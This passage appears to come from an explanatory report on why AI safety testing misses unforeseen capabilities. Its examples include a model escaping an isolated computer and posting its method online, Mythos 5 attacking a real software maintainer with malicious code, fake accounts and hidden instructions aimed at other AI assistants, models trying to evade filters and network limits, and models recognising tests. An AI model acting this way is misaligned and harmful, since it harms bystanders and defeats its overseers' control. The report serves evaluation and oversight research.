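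Anthropic also failed to foresee how early versions would use their skills. Before making the first version widely available to staff, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, a step it had never taken before. In a later test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from an isolated computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked.

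Anthropic admits that it did not know how risky these versions were when it began using them. Its automated tests did not imitate well the long sessions on networked computers where such incidents happened. Anthropic attributes the incidents to reckless attempts to complete tasks, not to hidden goals. It changed the training several times in response and has not seen equally severe incidents with the final version.

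### Project Glasswing

Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing, which gives organisations that maintain important software a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar models. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations received access. Anthropic provided free use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out safeguards against catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model.

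The restriction could only delay wider access to these abilities. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues expected models with similar abilities to become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic planned to develop safeguards that block dangerous requests, and to test those safeguards first on a less capable Opus model. In October 2026, it moved Glasswing's members into a larger programme that gives security professionals one of three levels of access, depending on their work.

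Fixing the flaws has been much slower than finding them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reported in May that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that the company's own scans of open-source projects had found over 29,000 possible vulnerabilities by October, but people had been able to review only about 6,000.

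By November, the total had reached 37,966, according to the security company VulnCheck in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Anthropic's public list marked only 217 as fixed. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the list covers only flaws Anthropic reports to open-source projects, so it omits those that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly repair in their own software.

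## Why unforeseen capabilities make safety testing hard

The worst thing a Go program can do is lose, so even KataGo's hidden weakness could only lead to lost games. A general model with access to a computer can write software, send messages and advise people on laboratory work, and nobody can list everything else it might do. Its testers have to choose which dangers to look for, and a reassuring result covers only those dangers and the methods used to test for them.

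### Abilities nobody thought to test

Companies write tests for dangers they can identify. Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk covers chemical and biological weapons, automated research, and models that act against their developers' intentions, and the company also tests models for hacking skills. A model could pass all these tests and still have a dangerous ability that none of them covers.

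The usual remedy is open-ended red-teaming, in which people try to get harmful or surprising results from a model without following a fixed list of questions. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked more than a dozen experts to explore every stage of a biological attack with the model. The experts rated its help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant it saved an expert meaningful time and 4 meant it offered insights few experts could supply. The median rating was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

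These experts could ask any question about biological attacks, but not about other subjects. Several found that the model helped most in the areas they knew least about, and one warned that people may not notice mistakes outside their own field. Red-teaming can prove that an ability exists, but it can't rule one out, because the experts may have tried the wrong things.

Testers sometimes find surprises while testing for something else. In July 2026, AISI was measuring how well a later model, Claude Mythos 5, could hack by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without its usual safeguards against hacking. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

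*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes the worst run, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project, created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted. The exercise was meant to test whether the model could break into a network, and it also revealed that the model would attack bystanders to do so.

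AISI has since built a test for this behaviour, with 100 simulated scenarios. Tests are often added this way, after the first case has been found. To find cases sooner, companies also monitor models in use. Anthropic detected occasional attempts by Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, to get round safety filters or network restrictions while staff were using it. Monitoring doesn't require anyone to predict which task will cause trouble, but someone still has to define what counts as suspicious, and the model has already acted by the time a problem is detected.

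### Failing a test does not prove inability

A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester didn't bring it out. Elicitation is the effort to bring out a model's full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) measured how well elicitation works by hiding abilities on purpose. The researchers trained models to answer well only when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. In programming, for example, a model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The researchers then tried to recover the hidden skill without the password.

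On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on one good worked example often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice exam questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each example contains less information. Training on one kind of problem also restored performance on others, including some that the researchers had hidden behind a different password.

When the examples came from a weaker model, the locked model outperformed that model but stayed below its own full ability, however many examples it received. When testers had only poor examples but could recognise a good answer, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the skill, provided the examples were not too poor. Greenblatt and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning may be unreliable for abilities that exceed those of the people writing the examples. They hid the abilities by fine-tuning,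 and abilities hidden in some other way might be harder to recover.

Fine-tuning also doesn't show what a model could do with better supporting software. One of Anthropic's tests asks a model to make code run faster, and the company equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of work. Claude Opus 4.6 fell just short of that mark with the standard software, at 190-fold, but reached 427-fold with an experimental version. Mythos Preview, a newer model, reached 399-fold with the standard software, so on this task the experimental software raised Opus 4.6's result slightly more than switching to the newer model would have.

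Davidson and colleagues described this problem in 2023 in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They reviewed improvements that people had added to finished models, such as web browsers and better prompts. Most raised benchmark scores as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and they usually cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. Anyone with access to a model can make such improvements after safety testing, so a test result can go out of date even if the model itself doesn't change.

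Testers can reduce the risk by trying hard to get the best performance from a model. In its automated biology tests, Anthropic gives models suitable tools, rewrites prompts after studying failures, and includes a version without safeguards so that refusals don't lower the score. It reports the best score from any version. Even so, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model, so a score is best read as a lower limit on what a model can do.

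### When models pass the tests

A test can rule out a dangerous ability only while models fail it. Anthropic used to give its models a set of automated research tasks that any system able to speed up AI research would have to manage, so failing them indicated that a model lacked that ability. Mythos Preview and the models just before it exceeded the best human performance on every task. The tests can therefore no longer rule out the ability, but passing them doesn't prove that a model could do a researcher's job.

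The same thing has happened in biology. Anthropic sets a level for each test at which it considers the result notable:

| Test | Notable level | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning how to obtain a virus, first task | above 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Planning how to obtain a virus, second task | above 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.221 (average expert) | 0.483 | 0.574 |
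| Critical mistakes in a laboratory plan written by a biologist with the model's help | fewer than 1.8 of 18 | 6.6 | 4.3 |

Only the last test in the table still gives a reassuring result. In that trial, biologists with doctorates had up to 16 hours to write a complete plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 mistakes, each of which would make the procedure fail. Trials like this leave more room for improvement than exam questions do, but they are small and slow. Twelve people worked with Mythos Preview and ten with Opus 4.6. Anthropic had to use an earlier version of Mythos Preview because repeating the trial on the final version would have taken too long. It used automated tests to check that the two versions had similar abilities.

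As models pass the clear-cut tests, Anthropic relies more on trends in overall ability and on its own staff's opinions of the model. It calls the trends noisy and backward-looking, and the opinions subjective. Newer tests can help for a while. In one, models design RNA sequences using a small set of unpublished measurements. The company Dyno Therapeutics had already given this task to 57 people. Mythos Preview's average score was in the top quarter of human scores but below the best. A later model may pass this test too, and evaluators would then need a harder one.

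### Models that recognise a test

Test results are hard to interpret if models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models can tell tests from real use. They collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, showed them to 12 models, and asked up to five questions about each record, such as whether the conversation seemed to have arisen naturally. Each record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

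They then calculated the probability that a randomly chosen test scores higher than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition would give 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones. The experiment shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not how often they think about it unprompted or whether they then behave differently.

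The AISI incident provides evidence on both points. In the original run, Mythos 5's written reasoning described the people it was attacking as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the situation without internet access and changed the model's summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When the summary included about four pieces, the model usually said, if asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds. Yet when it was left to continue its task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16. After the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

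The researchers found that Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, the model concluded that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons they found favoured the conclusion that let the model continue.

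They then ran eight models through the 100 simulated scenarios. In each one, the model had a permitted target and had already failed to break into it. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often its reasoning stated that the results of its actions were fabricated:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
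|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Awareness of a test could raise or lower these rates. GPT-6 Astra may have attacked more often than it would in reality because it treated the scenario as unreal. The newer Claude models may have attacked less often because they treated the scenario as a possible test of their behaviour. Mythos 5 flagged a possible test in only 2 per cent of runs, and its successors flagged one much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement since Mythos 5 comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

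A model can also have a low attack rate because attacking is difficult. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles, while Opus 5 usually reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. The two models' attack rates are almost the same, but GPT-5.5's might rise if attacking became easier.

More realistic tests would help, as would methods for examining the network's internals. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers weakened a model's internal signs of recognising a test, and its behaviour changed. Until such methods are reliable, Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says that the situation is simulated. Such claims can be wrong, as when Mythos 5 made one about a real person.

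### Behaviour too rare for the sample

Some behaviour is so rare that ordinary tests will probably miss it. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 uses. The probability of seeing it at least once in 10,000 trials is

1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

or just under 10 per cent. Testers would need about 300,000 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, while a service that handles a billion requests a day would produce it about 10,000 times a day. Conversely, if 10,000 trials show no failures, a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 is still plausible.

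Opus 5 attempted to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses that Anthropic monitored. A test with 1,000 responses would have had less than a 10 per cent chance of including such an attempt, even if test conditions had matched real use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to estimate such risks from small tests. A request that fails to produce a harmful answer a thousand times may still have a small chance of producing one. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability, p. For one specific harmful answer, they can calculate p directly from the probabilities the model gives to its tokens, without generating millions of responses. The forecast then has four steps:

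1. Measure p for a sample of requests, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a dangerous chemical.
2. Give each request a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the straight line log S = aψ + b, where S is the share of requests that score above ψ. The slope a is negative because high scores are rare.
4. To forecast the riskiest of n requests, set S to 1/n and solve for ψ, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a. Then convert ψ back into p.

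The line in step 3 comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. The theory implies that −log p for the riskiest of n requests falls as a power law in n. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a p of one in a million and the riskiest of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −log p (in base 10) falls from 6 to 4, so each tenfold increase in requests multiplies it by two thirds. It should be 2.67 for 10,000 requests and 1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 requests would then produce the harmful answer about once in 60 attempts, even though the sample of 1,000 probably showed no failures.

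Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models and their versions from before safety training. Forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000 requests, made from samples of 100 to 1,000, were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86 per cent. Some errors were much larger, which raised the average error to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that also used the ordinary requests.

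The method depends heavily on which ten requests are the riskiest in the sample, and it assumes that real users will make the same kinds of requests as the testers. It also works only for behaviours that developers have described, because they can't calculate the probability of an answer they haven't specified. Within those limits, it can warn developers before the first failure, which a count of failures cannot do.

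Companies can also search records of what their models have already done. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had connected them to the internet. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records and found three of the cases. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access.

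The company then searched 481 million records. A first filter flagged 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four cases and no others of similar severity. This is reassuring about one known kind of incident, but the risk could still be higher than four in 481 million because most of the models had no opportunity to break into a real system.

### From test scores to harm

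A model's high score on a test of dangerous knowledge doesn't show how much harm someone could do with the model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied this in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use ordinary websites, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

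The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The group with AI did better at growing cells, succeeding 69 per cent of the time compared with 55 per cent, but this difference could be due to chance. Its members also got further on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

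The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials for one of the harder tasks. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Leading models at the time already outperformed experts on several written biology tests, so Hong and colleagues conclude that a gap exists between performance on such tests and usefulness in a laboratory.

So few people finished that the trial can't rule out a substantial effect. Combining all the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times. The trial is good evidence that test scores overstated the danger from novices in 2025, but weak evidence about the models of late 2026, which may help more.

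Hacking has no comparable gap, because a model with internet access can carry out an attack itself. When Mythos 5 attacked the software maintainer, no inexperienced human had to carry out its instructions. Simulated attacks may still overstate the danger, since the practice networks AISI used for Mythos Preview had no defenders. Testers therefore need to judge separately for each danger how much a high score means, and trials with real people take months. By the time Hong's team published its results in February 2026, newer models had already replaced the ones it had studied.

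### Thresholds, margins and staged release

AI companies try to prepare for unforeseen capabilities by deciding in advance, in their safety policies, what they will do when a model becomes dangerous. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. The higher one concerns new weapons.

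Such thresholds are hard to define. In April 2026, Anthropic's higher threshold covered any model that could significantly help capable groups make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes. The company admitted that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a literal reading of this definition, simply by making people more productive. By July, it had changed the definition so that a model crosses the threshold if it can replace the few world-leading specialists such a project would otherwise need. The new wording better matches the danger Anthropic has in mind, but a company that can rewrite a threshold after seeing the test results has a lot of freedom in applying it.

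Safety margins allow for errors in the tests. Anthropic says it can't be confident whether its models cross the lower biology threshold, so it treats them as if they do and filters dangerous requests. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, used a different kind of margin. The company planned to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that includes better methods as well as more computing power) and after every three months of fine-tuning. It wanted the tests to give a warning well before a model reached a threshold, so that the model could not cross it between tests.

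Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 provided for a preliminary assessment of a new model, followed if necessary by a comprehensive one. It called for the comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of further improvements. These intervals are large compared with how far ahead researchers can forecast. Snell and colleagues could predict when a missing skill would appear at most about a fourfold increase in compute ahead.

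OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes between "high" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and "critical" capability, which could open up new ones. A model with high capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one with critical capability also needs them during development. The earlier safeguards matter because a model can do damage before customers have access to it. For example, an early version of Mythos Preview posted details of an escape method online when Anthropic's staff were already using it.

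The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can sign to show that they comply with EU law, addresses unforeseen capabilities most directly. Signatories agree to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, run lighter tests at chosen points during development, and run open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour.

Staged release gives a model to a few users first and more later. Anthropic staged access to Mythos Preview's hacking skills and has since varied access by ability. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at exploiting security flaws, so Anthropic lets all its users search for flaws in readable source code. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, a method attackers use more often. A first stage with 300,000 uses would also have a 95 per cent chance of revealing a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 uses, if early users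 resemble later ones and somebody notices it.

Anthropic made its rules more flexible in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy linked each capability level to required safeguards, and that Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. The new version relies more on regular reports about overall risk. These can include evidence that nobody anticipated when setting the pass marks, which is useful once models pass most of the tests, but they leave more to the company's judgement. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) says in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Since April, the trust that helps oversee Anthropic has been able to request outside reviews of the risk reports.

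### Could tests catch a sudden jump?

A threshold gives useful warning only if models approach it gradually enough for testers to notice. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that its newest model had not crossed the higher biology threshold, but doubts that the tests would catch a step change in advance. Saturated tests strengthen his case because they can't distinguish a small improvement from a large one. Anthropic also sometimes omits slow trials for models that it doesn't consider its most capable overall, which strengthens his case further. Opus 5, for instance, did slightly better than Mythos 5 on some automated biology tests, although Anthropic judged Mythos 5 stronger at biology on other evidence.

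The best counterargument is that progress on broad measures has been fairly regular, and even the largest recent surprise was limited. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview's hacking skills were only about seven months ahead of the trend. A company that had prepared its safeguards a year before the trend reached a dangerous level would probably have been ready, but waiting until its best existing model did better on tests would have left it unprepared, because the earlier Opus 4.6 could hardly write a working browser exploit.

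Trends are therefore a good reason to prepare early, and the size of past jumps gives some idea of how early. But an ability nobody has measured has no trend line, and the first warning may come from someone using the model for something else.
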